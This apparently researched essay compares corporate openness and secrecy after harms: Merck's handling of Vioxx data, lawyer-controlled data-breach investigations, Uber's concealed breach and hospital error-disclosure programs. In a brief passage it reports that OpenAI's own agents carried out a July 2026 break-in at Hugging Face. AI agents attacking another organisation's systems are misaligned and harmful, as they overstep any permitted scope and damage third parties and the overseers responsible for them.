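The early verdicts were mixed. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to a widow. State limits on punitive damages would have cut that to about $26 million, and an appeals court later threw out the verdict. Merck won the next trial, in New Jersey, that November. Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer wrote in response to Krumholz, Ross and colleagues' *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that by January 2007 the company had won more than two-thirds of the cases juries had decided.

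The number of lawsuits still grew, from more than 7,000 in December 2005, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*, to about 27,000 by November 2007. Merck then agreed to settle most of them together for $4.85 billion, according to ABA Journal's *Merck Ghostwriters Behind Favorable Vioxx Articles*, or roughly $180,000 per lawsuit before lawyers' fees. Merck's victories had lowered what plaintiffs could expect from a jury, and the deadline for new claims had passed in most states, so the company could estimate its total bill. It admitted no fault but, unlike Character.AI, disclosed how much it would pay.

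### The three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR article left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking Vioxx. They became public through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, rather than through lawsuits. The journal's editors noticed them when the FDA published the updated figures in 2001, and assumed that the authors had learned of the three cases too late to include them.

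Plaintiffs' lawyers then used a subpoena to obtain a memo dated July 5, 2000. Curfman and colleagues concluded from the memo that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and at least two weeks before submitting their first revision. ABC News reported that Curfman learned of the extra heart attacks when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him under oath on November 21, 2005, but the editors said they had known of the cases for four years and that the new information was when the authors had known.

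The omission also affected the authors' conclusion that heart risk differed between patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history and those who didn't need it. In the first group, 8 people on Vioxx had heart attacks and nobody on naproxen did. All three missing cases were in the second, larger group, where they raised the Vioxx count from 9 to 12, against 4 on naproxen. Even the corrected difference fell just short of statistical significance. The editors called the authors' distinction between the groups misleading. A doctor who relied on it might have thought Vioxx fairly safe for anyone without heart trouble. The editors also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

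Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date. It had told the FDA about them in 2000, and they came up at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. A cut-off date is normal and justifies leaving late cases out of the main analysis, but it is a weaker reason for not mentioning them at all. Mayer added that the journal voiced its concern only after plaintiffs' lawyers had sought its editor's testimony. The editors did have their own reputation to protect, but the memo's date is evidence whatever their motives were.

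Their editorial was part of the reason a New Jersey judge in 2006 ordered a new trial in a case Merck had won the previous November. The plaintiff, Frederick Humeston, won the second trial.

### Two ways of counting deaths

In April 2008 the medical journal JAMA published two papers based on documents from the lawsuits. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal of the University of Washington wrote the one on patient deaths, *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*. It compared Merck's internal analyses with what the company told the FDA and what it published. The trials tested whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease in older people.

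In April 2001 a Merck statistician combined two of the trials and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx, compared with 12 among 1,078 assigned to placebo. After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician estimated that patients on Vioxx had three times the risk of dying. Three months later Merck sent the FDA a safety report that showed a much smaller difference in deaths between the two groups.

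| Trial | Deaths in Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | Deaths in Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Alzheimer's disease | 13 on Vioxx, 3 on placebo | 14 on Vioxx, 8 on placebo |
| Patients with mild memory problems | 21 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo | 15 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo |
| Both | 34 on Vioxx, 12 on placebo | 29 on Vioxx, 17 on placebo |

The statistician had used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they later stop taking the pills. For the memory trial, Merck's report to the FDA counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days after it ended. This on-treatment method removed six deaths from the Vioxx total and none from the placebo total. For the Alzheimer's trial, Merck extended the count to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Either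 choice might be defensible alone, but both made Vioxx look safer.

Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge that an on-treatment analysis can be better at detecting harm that occurs only while people are taking a drug. But it can miss harm that persists after they stop, and it can mislead when patients stop because the drug made them ill.

The FDA still noticed the excess deaths, and in December 2001 it asked whether the independent boards overseeing the memory trial knew about them. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It also disclosed that the trial had no safety board, and that it had not told the ethics committees at the trial's sites because it did not believe there was a safety issue. Yet slides that Merck had circulated for an internal meeting in November combined data from three trials and showed a difference in deaths so large that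 chance would produce it only about once in a thousand times if Vioxx had no effect.

The memory trial ran for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal believe a safety board would have stopped the trial early. When Merck's researchers published the results of the two trials in 2004 and 2005, they reported the deaths without a statistical test and described Vioxx as "well tolerated".

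Peter Kim, the head of Merck's research laboratories, replied that the company had given the FDA complete mortality data, according to American Medical News (2008). Psaty and Kronmal agree that Merck submitted the intention-to-treat data in 2003, so the dispute is about the two years before that. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *JAMA articles say Merck used Vioxx ghostwriters* (2008) reports a different argument from Merck's lawyer Jim Fitzpatrick, who said that Merck had told the FDA in July 2001 that more patients had died on Vioxx, and that factors unrelated to the drug had caused those deaths.

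Kronmal's analysis of the final data casts doubt on Fitzpatrick's explanation. Cancer deaths were almost equal (12 on Vioxx and 11 on placebo), but heart disease killed 21 patients on Vioxx and 6 on placebo. Deaths from other causes were also twice as common on Vioxx, which is harder to explain by the drug's effect on the heart.

Other drug companies can take two precautions from the paper, giving every large trial an independent safety board and counting every death until the trial ends. According to Fitzpatrick, Merck had used outside scientists to monitor its late-stage trials since 2006.

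### Ghostwriters and paid experts

In the other JAMA paper, *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib*, Joseph Ross and three colleagues examined about 250 court documents and 96 published articles about Vioxx. According to the documents, Merck employees or writers the company had hired drafted articles and then recruited academics to appear as authors. Of the 24 articles on clinical trials, 22 disclosed that Merck had paid for the work, but only 36 of the 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Missing disclosures matter more in reviews, which doctors often rely on for an independent opinion.

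A statement from the Senate Finance Committee (2008) cited documents showing that Merck had hired a publishing company to draft manuscripts about its Vioxx studies. Merck objected that JAMA's writers had not consulted the academics. In a rebuttal carried by the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen, Merck quoted Stephen Ferris, an author of one of the Alzheimer's papers, who called the ghostwriting accusation "simply false". Ferris had done scientific work on the study as a member of a committee that reviewed events in it. That answers the charge that he had little to do with the research, but it does not establish who wrote the first draft.

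Merck also attacked the researchers' independence. ABA Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal, noted that five of the six researchers behind the two papers, all except Psaty, had been paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck. Harlan Krumholz, a co-author of the ghostwriting paper, had testified that he and his assistants would receive roughly $300,000 for their work up to January 2007, according to Mayer. In a press release, Merck said many of the claims were "false, misleading" or lacked context, and complained that it had no chance to respond before publication.

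The researchers were paid as experts for the plaintiffs, which gives readers good reason to doubt how they chose their documents. Plaintiffs' lawyers search a company's files for the most damaging material, and experts who work from that selection may see few memos in which employees behaved well. The payment is a much weaker reason to doubt the death counts, because Merck's own statistician produced the most damaging ones. Psaty and Kronmal also put the documents online, where anyone could check them.

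### Do lawsuits hide information or produce it?

Fear of lawsuits suppresses some information, as GM's advice to avoid writing the word "defect" shows. But the Vioxx lawsuits revealed information that Merck had not volunteered and the FDA had not published.

In *Law and Reputation*, law professor Roy Shapira disputes the common view that a company's fear for its reputation can replace the threat of being sued. When bad news breaks, he argues, customers and investors soon learn what happened but know little about how it happened. They can't tell an unforeseeable mistake from a danger that managers ignored, so they often punish a company too much or too little. Lawsuits can correct this by establishing what managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have acted.

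By October 2004, anyone following the news knew that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. The lawsuits made public the July 2000 memo and the April 2001 analysis of deaths, which let outsiders judge Merck's conduct as well as its drug.

Lawsuits can also clear a company. *Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) describes how Audi's US reputation collapsed after a television programme claimed that its cars accelerated by themselves. Under cross-examination, a woman featured in the programme admitted telling police that she had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Federal investigators also found no fault in the cars, and Audi quoted their report in newspaper advertisements.

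Shapira's best evidence comes from his study of journalistic investigations that won Pulitzer Prizes between 1995 and 2015. Legal documents played a crucial role in more than half of them (*Law as Source*, 2020). Prizewinning investigations are not typical news stories, however. In a study of financial misconduct that he cites, the filing of a lawsuit helped break the news in only 73 of 1,099 cases, or about 7%. The two figures are compatible because lawsuits seldom break the news but can supply much of the detail later.

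Such details can take years to become public. The journal's editors published their findings from the July 2000 memo more than five years after it was written, and Psaty and Kronmal's paper appeared seven years after the analysis it described. By then the documents could help patients in later trials, but not the people who had taken Vioxx.

Shapira's argument also depends on outsiders being able to see the records. Judges often let both sides keep discovery documents confidential unless someone uses them in open court. The Disinformation Chronicle's opinion piece *We must reform the law to force corporate documents into the public* criticizes how seldom such documents become public. Some of the Vioxx documents became public because Humeston's case went to trial. As an expert witness, Kronmal had seen others that he could not use in the paper. If Merck had settled the first cases secretly,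 JAMA's readers might never have seen any of the documents.

Private arbitration can block public access to evidence even earlier, by keeping disputes out of court. Shapira points out that reporters who exposed fake accounts at the bank Wells Fargo relied heavily on documents from employees' lawsuits over pay. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, employers can send such disputes to private arbitration. A chatbot company could similarly keep evidence about its product out of court by requiring arbitration in its terms of use. Regulators can also limit what the public learns by accepting a large payment from a company without publishing a detailed account of what it did.

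Shapira suggests a safety valve: courts would release information about earlier disputes once people had filed a set number of similar ones. This might have exposed a pattern like the one in GM's airbag claims sooner. But GM settled some of those claims before anyone sued, so a rule that counted only lawsuits would have missed them.

Discovery also works only if employees write things down. Outsiders could eventually read about the excess deaths because Merck's statistician recorded them in a memo. A company that studied the Vioxx cases could run better trials, or it could tell its statisticians to report bad news by phone to avoid leaving a record. Any estimate of how much lawsuits reveal should therefore subtract the records people avoid making for fear of lawsuits, though nobody can count them.

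### Why Tylenol is a poor model for admitting fault

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, which made the painkiller, warned the public, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million, and brought the drug back in tamper-resistant packaging. Tylenol regained most of its lost sales within about a year. Business schools and public relations advisers have cited the recall ever since as proof that openness is good for business.

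The recall was quick and expensive, and it may have saved lives. But the poisoner had tampered with the capsules after they reached shops, so Johnson & Johnson could announce that its product was dangerous without admitting any wrongdoing. The authorities had also already linked the deaths to Tylenol, so the company had no secret to keep. Shapira argues that the market at first punished Johnson & Johnson too harshly, for something it had not done. The company gained by publicising the facts because they showed that it was not responsible for the poisonings.

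Merck's position was very different from that of Tylenol's maker. To give a frank account in 2001, Merck would have had to tell patients that its own drug might be killing people. That would have threatened a product that later earned more than $2 billion a year and given every plaintiff an admission to use against the company in court. Tylenol's recovery is therefore very weak evidence about whether a frank account would have benefited Merck.

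Johnson & Johnson was also less open about its own decisions. Victims' families sued, arguing that it should have sold the capsules in tamper-evident packaging. The company denied that it could have foreseen the crime, and in 1991 it settled with the families for an undisclosed sum.

Among the AI cases, Hugging Face's announcement of the July 2026 break-in is closest to the Tylenol recall, because Hugging Face was the victim and could explain the attack without accepting blame. OpenAI could not do that because its own agents had carried out the attack.

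A company whose product has failed can learn more from Odwalla, a juice maker with a reputation for social responsibility. In 1996 its contaminated apple juice made several young children ill. Managers said that they could not have anticipated the contamination, and customers largely believed them. Plaintiffs' lawyers then used discovery to obtain internal documents showing that managers had known of possible health hazards and ignored warnings. According to Shapira, Odwalla's reputation fell sharply only after those documents came out. Its managers would have done better to check their own files before saying that they could not have anticipated the contamination.

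## Data breaches investigated under lawyers' control

The Vioxx lawsuits exposed what Merck knew because its staff had written it down. After a data breach, lawyers often try to leave much less in writing for plaintiffs to find. The company usually needs outside specialists to work out how the hackers got in. Interviews with people in this business suggest that many of those specialists no longer write up their conclusions, even for the company that hired them.

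### How lawyers come to run the investigation

A hacked company often begins by calling an emergency number in its cyber-insurance policy. Many insurers route that call to an independent law firm (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response*). The lawyers, who often call themselves breach coaches, then hire forensic investigators to reconstruct the attack from server logs and other digital traces. The company, the law firm and the investigators usually sign a contract under which the investigators take instructions from the lawyers and report to them first.

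Lawyers who direct a breach investigation hope that a court will shield the investigators' work, either under attorney-client privilege as help with legal advice or under work-product protection as preparation for a lawsuit. If the company hired the same investigators directly to find the weakness and repair its network, plaintiffs could usually demand their report. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

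Judges look past the wording of the contract to what the investigators actually did, and they have reached different results on fairly similar arrangements.

| Breached company and year of ruling | How the company organised the investigation | Could it withhold the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | One team worked for the lawyers and another for the business | Yes |
| Experian, 2017 | The investigators had worked for Experian before, but on a separate job | Yes |
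| Premera, 2017 | The investigators carried on with an existing job under new supervisors | No |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | The company described two investigations, but nothing showed that the second team did any work | No |
| Marriott, 2021 | IBM already worked for Marriott but signed a new contract involving its lawyers | Yes |

### Why Capital One had to hand over its report

In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after confirming the breach. Four days later, the bank and Debevoise signed a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant delivered its report to the lawyers on September 4. Customers, who had filed dozens of lawsuits by then, asked for the report.

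A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand it over in May 2020, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order that June in *In re Capital One*. The judges applied a two-part test. Capital One had to show that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed. It also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report if no lawsuit had been in prospect. Capital One failed on the second part for three main reasons:

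- The bank had kept Mandiant on call since 2015, and a contract from January 2019 already promised the same services, including a final report.
- It first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget. It relabelled the later payments as legal costs afterwards.
- It shared the report with about 50 employees, its board, its accountant and four regulators, which suggested that it needed the findings to run the bank.

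Capital One argued that, without the threat of lawsuits, Mandiant would have concentrated on repairs. Trenga found this argument "hollow" because the two contracts described the same work. The bank also warned that the ruling would push companies to stop keeping investigators on call, or to hire firms they didn't know in an emergency. He replied that they could use different vendors, contracts or teams for legal work.

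The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, as it concerned only work-product protection. The plaintiffs received the report under a protective order, which limited who could see it, and Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* noted that the magistrate judge had refused, for the time being, to order the release of related investigation materials. Capital One's loss therefore did not give other banks access to Mandiant's report, though they could still learn the technical cause of the breach from other sources. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) summarised it as a server that could be tricked into making requests for an attacker, a weakness in Amazon's cloud service, and an ability to decrypt the stored data.

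The day after Trenga's ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020) suggested that companies decide after each breach "whether a report is necessary" and, if it is, limit who sees it outside the legal department. One lawyer later told researchers that written reports had fallen from about 75% of cases before *Capital One* to less than 25% after it. Another had received no reports since the ruling, "because I tell them not to". Trenga had suggested separating legal work from business work, but these lawyers found it safer to have no report.

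### What lawyers told investigators not to write

The best evidence on how common it has become for lawyers to control breach investigations is from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Between 2020 and 2022, they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They started from 24 public insurance panels, which list the firms an insurer approves for its customers, and contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two. They added large law firms from public rankings, other firms known for this work, and people recommended by earlier interviewees. They spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and to investigators from 65% of the equivalent security firms.

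None of the 23 lawyers encouraged investigators to write a final report in every case, and about half routinely told them not to. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were the most likely to forbid one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped shape it. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers asked for a few slides or a timeline instead, or wrote their own summary for the client because a court would be more likely to protect it.

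Lawyers were more willing to allow a full report when a company had good security or had harmed nobody, and less willing when its security was very poor or it was likely to be sued. One lawyer said that some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". As a result, companies with very poor security, which had the most to learn from a breach, were the least likely to have a written explanation of it.

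Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff hurt in a later breach can point to the six it didn't make. A judge may also read general security advice as a sign that the investigators were working for the business rather than for its lawyers. Many lawyers thought giving the advice orally was enough, but several disagreed. One investigator pointed out that a company may need to block 7,000 internet addresses, which is too many to read out.

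### What the company's own staff lose

The people who repair the network are often not allowed to hear the full findings. To strengthen a later claim of privilege, most of the lawyers limited important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical employees would join a call to explain how a system worked, then be asked to leave before the others discussed what had gone wrong.

A written report also remains available after the people who took part in the investigation have left. Without one, a new security manager may not know what the investigators advised two years earlier or whether the company followed the advice. Managers also lose a useful argument for a bigger budget. In one case, a client's technical team wanted a particular improvement, so the investigator listed it as the top priority in the report.

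Trying to keep an investigation privileged can also slow down the emergency work. Some lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the client, because a court is less likely to see them as part of the client's normal operations. These investigators then have to learn the network while the hackers may still be inside it. Investigators also complained that they had to send requests through lawyers when digital evidence could disappear within hours.

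Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers' involvement did much less harm before a breach. Some lawyers softened security assessments or kept them as drafts, and one described a report full of red warnings as "a plaintiff's dream". But most interviewees thought companies still tested their defences, because preventing a breach mattered more to them than avoiding a damaging document.

### How insurers helped create a system that hides data from them

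Insurers gave lawyers much of their power over investigations. They send a steady flow of cases to a few law firms on their panels, and earlier research found that four firms held most of these relationships. Some firms handle thousands of cases a year in a standard way, which people in the business call running a "breach mill". Investigators depend on the lawyers for their next job, and one called the breach coach "the most important client", so they have good reason to follow the lawyers' instructions.

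It made sense for insurers to involve lawyers because early cyber claims mostly concerned stolen personal data, and the resulting lawsuits were expensive. Since about 2018, more claims have involved ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Woods and colleagues point out that these cases carry less risk of a lawsuit, but insurers have kept much of the procedure they built for stolen data.

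Insurers almost never receive a written forensic report on the breaches they pay for. Lawyers worry that sharing one would waive privilege, and no court had settled the question when the researchers published. Some also fear that an insurer would use the findings to refuse a claim or raise premiums. Lawyers usually answer insurers' factual questions by phone instead. One insurance broker described being shown slides that insurers could not keep or photograph.

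The secrecy of forensic reports makes it hard for insurers to learn which security measures prevent losses. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rewrote the company's method for judging risk from personal understanding, "not from real data". Better access to the reports would not have fully solved the problem, since another insurer admitted that most of the industry did not know how to read them. Insurers accepted the secrecy partly because they would have to pay if a leaked report helped a plaintiff win.

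A few insurers were starting to demand investigators' reports. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and the client gave in. Another had drafted a policy that would require customers to share every report their investigators produced.

### How much the interviews can prove

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They did not choose interviewees at random, so "about half" describes the lawyers they interviewed and may not hold for all breach lawyers. They also left out companies' own general counsels. They took notes instead of recording because recording made people uncomfortable, but they sent all participants a summary to check and made only minor changes.

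Many interviewees also had something to gain from their answers. Investigators can sell more work when they write recommendations and deal directly with clients, and several lawyers dismissed those recommendations as marketing. Lawyers may exaggerate the danger of lawsuits because doing so keeps them in charge. But the two groups described the same practice even though they disagreed about whether it did harm, which makes their accounts more convincing.

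The study did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches afterwards. Woods and colleagues, whose companion study drew on about 70 interviews, concluded that the overall effect of lawyer-led response is "hard to evaluate". They credited insurance with improving emergency planning, especially at smaller companies, which might otherwise have had nobody to call.

The study's stronger argument is that lawyers may not need to apply so much secrecy to every case. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and many suits end before discovery. To use invented figures, suppose 5 of every 100 breached companies are sued and 2 of those cases reach discovery. A lawyer who forbids reports in all 100 cases keeps two reports from plaintiffs, while the other 98 companies go without one and gain nothing in court. Nobody can identify the two cases in advance with certainty, but lawyers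 can make a reasonable guess from the size of the company and the kind of data stolen.

### Does privilege make investigators more candid?

The main defence of privilege is that people speak more freely when their words will not be used against them. An engineer who ignored a warning may admit it to a lawyer but keep quiet if a plaintiff could read the notes. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a company needs candour to improve its security, but that an unprotected assessment could become "a roadmap for plaintiffs".

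Lawyers can also stop a company from recording a wrong explanation for a breach too early. In one case, a chief executive immediately assumed that the hackers had got in through the IT director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that computer. If a report had included the first theory, a plaintiff might have treated it as an admission.

But privilege encourages candour only if people can rely on it. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) warns that courts have "increasingly chipped away" at the protection. In a 2024 ruling involving Samsung, for example, the court counted the wide circulation of an investigator's analysis against the company. Debevoise, which had represented Capital One, describes a "Catch-22" in which hiring investigators before a breach lets them work faster but weakens the claim that what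 they do afterwards is legal work.

Debevoise still thinks companies can protect a report, but it recommends leaving remediation (repairs and improvements) out of the legal investigation and showing the report to few business or technical staff. A company could cover the repairs in a separate investigation, as Target did. However, the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed generally rejected running two investigations because of the cost. One thought Target's approach worked only because the payment-card industry required its own inquiry.

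Critics and defenders of privilege therefore share some ground, because lawyers who could be sure of protecting a full report would have less reason to forbid one. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that a breach would trigger, whether or not the company hired lawyers. It would cover internal discussions, and the company could share a report with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing it. They also suggest a rule like Rule 407 to keep a company's response to a breach from being used as proof that its earlier security was poor.

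On its own, that privilege would make it harder for victims to prove that a company had been careless. Companies might learn more from their own failures, but everyone else might learn even less. The researchers would therefore pair the privilege with a duty to disclose specified facts about serious breaches. A more ambitious version would require companies to preserve server logs and other evidence automatically, so that plaintiffs could investigate without relying on the company's report.

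### Where Uber's secrecy became a crime

A company can legally keep a lawyer's report private or decide not to commission one, but Uber's handling of a 2016 breach involved illegal conduct. That November, two hackers told the ride-hailing company that they had stolen data, which turned out to cover about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, had testified about the company's data security to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was still investigating a previous breach.

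Uber did not tell the FTC, which was already investigating an earlier breach, that hackers had stolen more data in 2016. It paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements promising to keep the breach secret and falsely stating that they had not taken any data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with the states.

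In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. His lawyers had argued that Uber's legal department was responsible for deciding what to disclose, and one of the department's lawyers had helped draft the hackers' agreements. His conviction shows that a lawyer's involvement does not necessarily make concealment lawful.

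Sullivan knew that the FTC was asking about exactly this kind of event, and he used a false document to disguise it, so his conviction does not mean that every company that keeps a breach quiet commits a crime. A breach lawyer who has no report to send but answers the FTC's questions accurately by phone is in a very different position. The lawyer has not deceived the FTC, though it might learn less than it would from a report.

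### Do AI companies investigate this way?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that there is "no reason to think AI will be immune" to the same problem. This prediction is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy with data breaches. There is no public evidence that an AI lab has told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report.

The closest example is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which outside lawyers worked with CrowdStrike. Breached companies use much the same arrangement, but OpenAI still published a detailed report. Cruise and GM also released long reports by law firms, so putting lawyers in charge does not always keep the findings secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's lawyers kept a fuller analysis private or removed anything from the published report.

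AI labs could be more open than most hacked companies. A retailer gains little by explaining how its network failed, but an AI lab needs written findings to train its next model safely. Labs also employ people who can study a model's behaviour, and they publish research to attract staff and customers.

OpenAI's silence about individual deaths linked to ChatGPT resembles the way lawyers handling data breaches put less in writing when a lawsuit is likely. But privacy could explain the silence just as well, so it is only weak evidence that lawyers are shaping the company's investigations.

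Insurers may have less influence over the largest AI labs than over hacked retailers. In 2025 OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its lawsuits might require, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A lab that pays its own claims does not have to call an insurer's hotline or choose from its panel, but it also has no insurer that could require it to write a report.

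Insurers could have more influence over the many businesses that use AI agents built on another company's model. If an agent causes a loss, an insurer may need to know whether the fault lay in the model or in how the business set up the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests rerunning the same prompts on the underlying model and checking the agent's activity records. It recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Like hacked companies, these businesses may resist because sharing the report with an insurer could make it available to plaintiffs.

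Better evidence about AI labs may come from the lawsuits against OpenAI. A party that withholds documents as privileged generally has to give its opponent a list describing them, including who wrote them and when. Such a list could show whether lawyers commissioned the company's investigations and whether anyone wrote a final report, though it would not reveal the findings.

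## Whether openness costs companies more than silence

Breach lawyers who tell investigators not to write a report assume that openness would hurt their client more than silence. Researchers can't test that assumption with a single case, because nobody knows what would have happened if Cruise had spoken sooner or OpenAI had published less. They can get closer to an answer by comparing many events, and the best data come from hospitals.

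### How Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors

Many doctors want to disclose their mistakes but worry that they will be sued if they do. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (Ross and Newman, 2021) describes a survey of 338 US physicians in which 95% felt obliged to tell a patient about a harmful error. Only 41% had ever disclosed a minor error, and 5% a major one. Some had probably never made a major error, so the gap between belief and practice is smaller than it looks.

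The University of Michigan Health System used to pass most claims to a defence lawyer. In July 2001 it began investigating each claim itself, admitting fault and offering compensation when it found an error. When it found no error, it explained why and, if necessary, fought the claim in court. By February 2003 it was also looking for injuries that had not led to a claim, using reports from staff, patients and families.

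*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. It counts any request for compensation as a claim, even one prompted by the hospital's own disclosure. The rates below are monthly, per 100,000 outpatient visits and hospital discharges.

| Measure | Before the programme | After |
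|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The lawsuit rate fell by 65%, while the fall in other claims was small enough to be chance. Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospitals' revenue. Staff reported 15,650 incidents to risk managers in the 2008 financial year, up from 2,660 in 2001. This increase suggests that staff were not hiding problems for fear that the hospital would admit them. It does not mean that care became more dangerous, because the reports covered any concern.

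The study had no control group of similar hospitals that kept the old approach over the same years. Michigan had capped some malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state while the programme ran. Based on its earlier experience, the health system had forecast a steady claims rate, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower. That is some evidence that the programme helped, but a forecast is a poor substitute for a control group. Several of the researchers worked for the health system, including one in its risk management department.

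Michigan also compensated fewer people, about 32 a year compared with 53 before. Care may have become safer, or patients may have been satisfied with an explanation. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that the hospitals might not have been disclosing every error, in which case part of the saving came from errors that patients were not told about.

### The better test in Massachusetts

Several Massachusetts hospitals adopted a similar programme from late 2012. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four of them with trends at similar hospitals without the programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by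 a US health agency, called this the most robust analysis so far because earlier studies had lacked a control group.

The result is less dramatic than Michigan's but more believable. It supports the claim that a hospital can be open without paying more, but only weakly supports the claim that openness saves money. Four hospitals are a small sample, and they chose to take part, so their managers may have been unusually committed.

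An earlier study of 989 harmful events at six Massachusetts hospitals from 2013 to 2015 helps explain why costs did not rise. According to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases*, about three-quarters of the injuries happened even though the care had met the required standard, and only 9% of the events qualified for compensation. The hospitals were therefore mostly explaining injuries for which they owed nothing. Only 5% of the events led to a claim or lawsuit.

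When the programme did lead to compensation, the median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for plaintiffs who won malpractice lawsuits nationwide. This comparison probably exaggerates the saving, because people with severe injuries are more likely to take a case to court.

In a review for the online law journal Jotwell, law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom welcomed the 2018 findings but raised two doubts. The researchers covered only the first four and a half years, and the benefits of earlier legal reforms had tended to fade. She also worried that hospitals may become selective about what they reveal once researchers stop watching. The second doubt still applies. The US agency that runs Medicare now asks hospitals to state whether they have such a programme, but Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that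 few organisations run one reliably.

Unlike breach lawyers, hospital managers seem to have learned from lawsuits to be more open about errors. Schwartz, writing in the New York University Law Review, surveyed healthcare staff across the country and interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and safety in hospitals. She found that hospitals had once avoided discussing errors for fear of liability but increasingly encouraged staff to be open with patients and each other, and that lawsuits helped hospitals' safety work. Managers may describe their own hospitals too kindly, but breach lawyers readily admitted that they discouraged written reports.

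One likely reason for the difference is who runs the investigation. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that investigations led by a hospital's safety staff are more likely to expose dangers because they do not have to wait for a lawsuit. Boothman, who also co-wrote the Michigan study, has a consulting firm, so he is not neutral. But GM's experience supports the argument, since its safety investigator paused his work while an expert hired for the Melton lawsuit finished his.

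### What changes with thousands of possible plaintiffs

A hospital usually discloses an error to one patient and family in a private meeting, and what it says there is of little use to a patient with a different injury. Every user can read an AI company's public analysis, and anyone harmed by the same fault can quote it. The hospital studies therefore measured the cost of private disclosure, which may be much lower than the cost of publishing an analysis.

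Engstrom estimated that only 2–3% of people hurt by medical error seek compensation. This low rate worried Studdert, Mello and colleagues, who modelled the effects of disclosure in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007). They concluded that predictions of fewer or cheaper lawsuits did not stand up to scrutiny, and that the more pressing question was how much litigation would grow.

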